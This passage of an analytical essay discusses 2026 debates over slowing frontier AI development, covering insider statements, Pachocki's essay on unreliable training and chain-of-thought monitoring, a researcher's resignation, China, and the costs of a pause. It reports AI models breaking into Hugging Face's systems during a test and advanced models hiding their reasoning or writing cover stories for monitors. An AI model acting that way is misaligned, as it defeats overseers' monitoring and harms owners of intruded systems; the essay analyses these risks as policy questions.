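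Staff at OpenAI and Google also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown that it wanted to cooperate. Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, expected American companies to reach an agreement fairly easily and considered a race with China the much greater threat.

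These people could all sign the request because it put off the questions that divide them. Someone who wants an indefinite ban and someone who wants America to stay ahead can both favour developing the tools, but they would probably disagree about when to use them. The statement is good evidence that many insiders expect to need more time, but weak evidence that they would support any particular slowdown.

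Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. Mowshowitz also wished the signatories had been more explicit about the danger, but he thought the vagueness was necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

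### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July statement without saying when a slowdown might be necessary. On 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave technical reasons for thinking that the time was close.

Companies have two main ways of training a model to behave well, and Pachocki considers both unreliable. The first is to reward good behaviour while the model practises tasks. This works well on average, but the model may not apply what it has learned to situations unlike those in training. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems kept to a limit against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned elsewhere. The second is to build on the examples of good behaviour in the text the model first learned from. Too much later training on very hard goals can weaken the effect of those examples, because the model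 may learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to fit whatever achieves the goal.

A company that cannot rely on its training can still monitor the model. OpenAI depends mainly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. It tries not to reward or penalise this text, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning out.

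He concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But he thought the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, some people will build agents meant to do harm, and others may use AI to engineer diseases, so defenders will need powerful AI to stop them.

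The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile. Defenders need AI they can trust, and Pachocki had just explained why nobody could be sure of having it. A model that protects a hospital's computers but sometimes breaks into other people's may not be worth using. Defenders also need better models than attackers have, but that does not require both sides' models to improve quickly. If every developer slowed down, attackers' models would improve more slowly too. Defence is therefore a strong reason for a developer not to slow down alone, but a much weaker one if the others would slow down as well.

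Pachocki also favoured continuing because safety research has often depended on general progress in AI, and this reason is harder to answer. Nobody could monitor a model's chain of thought, for instance, until models had learned to reason in writing. A long pause might therefore hold back the research it was supposed to help. But safety researchers would still have plenty to study in existing models, since by his own account nobody fully understands how those work.

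He concluded that OpenAI should direct more of its automated research towards alignment, and that companies should slow down voluntarily until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards. He added that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki also admitted that OpenAI was concentrating its research on recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he did not think greatly speeding up AI research was the right choice for researchers collectively. He was in much the same position as a developer in the two-developer example, who would prefer everyone to be careful but chooses haste. Nine days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies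 are “gambling with our lives”*. In a companion post described by Fortune, OpenAI reported that its researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

### Coxon's resignation

Within two days of Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching AI model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Fortune counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023.

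According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. This makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, although he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to lead to such compromises later. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. His account is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed, but not evidence that competition had already made the company less careful.

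Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said that employees' concern increased with seniority. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

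These are unusually clear examples of people recognising a hazard. The X-ray operators who ignored the sores on their hands mostly underestimated the harm, whereas Hubinger and Marks described a far greater danger and went on working for a company that might cause it. Their choice is not necessarily inconsistent, because they work on safety and may reasonably think they do more good inside the company than outside. That reason applied less to Coxon, who worked on how to train models.

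### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers said that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it had dropped its promise to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

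Soares signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Dietterich, a critic of the AI Impacts survey. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa also signed, although he had said in June, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't "really see the cause for concern" about self-improving AI.

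The signatories could agree because the statement is about Anthropic's honesty. A person can sign it without believing in the danger, since it says only that Anthropic warns of one. The complaint about lobbying can also unite people who disagree about regulation. Those who dislike regulation would object to lobbying for "self-serving regulation", as the statement puts it, while those who want more would object to the weakening of safety bills, which the organisers allege. The signatories may be right about Anthropic, but whether the company is honest does not settle whether AI development should slow down.

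Their suspicion nevertheless affects how much weight the companies' warnings deserve. Warning that a product could threaten humanity makes it sound powerful, and therefore valuable. Such a warning is easy to publish, and if it leads to regulation, a rich company can pay for safety tests that a newcomer may not be able to afford. In June, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology had complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

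A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look for evidence that does not depend on the companies, or that went against their interests or their employees' interests. Both kinds exist. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan, which would not make the company look good. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and reported it to the police before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

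The suspicion is more reasonable when it concerns what companies do about the dangers they describe. Arthur Roeder hid the danger of radium paint to protect his business, but AI companies may sometimes benefit from talking about danger. Outsiders should therefore judge a company more by the delays and rules it accepts than by its warnings. Pachocki asked for compulsory standards that would bind OpenAI, and Anthropic postponed its next model twelve days after the November statement. If Anthropic also worked to weaken safety bills, as the organisers say, that counts against it.

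### Models too dangerous to release

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios, after speaking to more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers told her that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote out a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. The disagreement went well beyond Coxon, though Mills had too few sources to establish how common these views are among thousands of employees.

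Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control, since one of the models that entered Hugging Face's systems was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A company could also keep racing in private by using its unreleased models to speed up its research. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised this problem in his comment on the July statement, fearing that rules that covered only public models would push the most advanced work out of sight and into the hands of a few.

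Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and neither company promised to stop training. Altman had also publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

### Would China stop?

People who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would not join it. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies carried on, a rival government might end up with the most capable AI. The world would still face the dangers of advanced AI, and the United States would have less influence over them.

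This is a strong argument against a long American pause, but the July signatories asked for an international effort instead. One of them was Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 proposal to prohibit superintelligence for its lack of detail and had since joined OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Some experts suggested an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with inspections and limits on both sides.

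The United States and China would find it hard to trust each other. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt a pause proposed by a company doing such work. Mistrust is more damaging because hidden training runs are difficult to detect, so neither government could easily prove that it was keeping its word.

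American companies could still slow down somewhat without China. If they were six months ahead, they could together spend four of those months on safety and stay ahead. This would require an agreement among a few companies in one country, which Zhao thought feasible. But they would need a good estimate of their lead, and the lead could disappear if someone stole a model. Once they had used up their lead, they would face the original problem again.

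### What a delay would cost

A slowdown would also postpone benefits. If advanced AI would save ten million lives a year through better medicine, a year's delay would mean ten million preventable deaths, to guard against a danger that may not exist. Ten million is 0.125% of the world's eight billion people. If the danger is extinction, the delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. For someone who accepts Hubinger's 10%, that is about an eightieth of the danger. If the whole danger is only one in a million, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed the danger entirely.

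A one-year pause might delay the benefits of AI by less than a year. As Favaro and Clark observed, greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, so some medical research would take just as long with better AI. People could also keep using existing models during a pause. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and the main difficulty became repairing them quickly enough. Defenders in that position need time more than they need a smarter model, so a pause would help them as long as attackers could not get better models in the meantime.

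Some people fear that a temporary slowdown would never end. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement promised to fight any permanent pause, and did not want "endless unachievable gates" to block progress. The history of recombinant DNA is encouraging, because NIH began relaxing its rules within three years as evidence of safety came in. But biologists could test the danger they feared almost directly, on mice. AI researchers have no comparable test that would prove a more capable system safe, so they might find it harder to agree when to lift a pause.

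### Pacing and collusion

An agreement between AI companies to slow down might look much like a cartel. Companies that agree to limit their research can save money and keep selling existing products longer. They can also write safety requirements that newcomers struggle to meet. Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, among the obstacles to coordination, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI also expected antitrust problems. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would leave control of AI in a few hands.

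The July signatories avoided part of this problem by asking the government to lead. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly, the lawmakers responsible for three state AI safety laws instead called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development. That might be faster, but it is the kind of private agreement that antitrust authorities would examine most closely.

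The effect on competition also depends on what the companies limit. If they all had to pass the same safety test before training a more capable model, they could still compete to pass it first, and newcomers could take it too. If they divided the available computing power among themselves, they would be protecting their market shares. A public rule could also be open to abuse, since companies can influence its wording. OpenAI influenced the wording of the July statement, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed it with some reluctance because he opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

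### "If we do not build it, others will"

According to Coxon, Anthropic stays in the race because it believes someone less responsible would otherwise get there first. Altman used a similar argument about Google in a 2015 email to Elon Musk. The argument works only if rivals are less careful than the company, would reach the same point almost as soon without it, and would keep about the same speed and level of care if it left.

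Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first self-improving AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company builds it and 20% if the careless one does.

| What the careful company does | How the rival responds | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the race | Races | 15% |
| Leaves | Carries on as before | 20% |
| Leaves | Takes more care because nobody is close behind | 12% |

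The careful company makes the world safer by staying if its rival would otherwise carry on as before. But the rival might become less dangerous once it had no competitor. Staying makes the world more dangerous only if the rival's danger would fall below 15%.

Extra time could have the same effect. If the company's departure delayed the first self-improving AI, safety researchers would have longer to prepare. At the rate of progress Gan assumed, less than four more months of safety research would reduce the rival's danger from 20% to 15%. Nobody knows the real rate, though, and it might fall if the departing company employed many of the best safety researchers.

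AI companies speed up partly in reaction to one another, so none can assume its rivals would have moved as fast without it. Google, for example, lowered its requirements for releasing chatbots after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A company can also misjudge how fast its rivals are moving, as the Americans did when they raced a German atomic bomb project that had mostly given up. Today's leading American AI companies know more about one another, and they are rarely more than a few months apart. They are probably right that a rival would soon catch up if one of them stopped.

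AI companies have less reason to be confident that a rival would be more careless. Every company can make that claim, and if three companies each stay in the race because they consider themselves the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. Each company knows its own precautions in detail but mostly hears about its rivals' mistakes. The scientists at Asilomar judged one another's experiments in much the same way.

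The argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, as is the case for matching a careless rival's safeguards. A company that builds a system it cannot control adds a second danger to the one its rival poses, unless it persuades or forces the rival to stop.

A company can slow down without leaving the field. Favaro and Clark argued that one laboratory's pause would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion the world needs. That may be true if rivals ignore the pause. But even in Gan's model, where most of the danger remains, one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A company can also delay for a few weeks, as Anthropic did in November, and explain what would persuade it to wait longer. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

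The argument is harder for a single employee to answer. Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do Coxon's work, so his departure may hardly have slowed the company. He asked researchers who remained whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. If most of the people who know how to train these models refused to continue, their employers could not easily replace them, but each person would have to trust the others to refuse as well.
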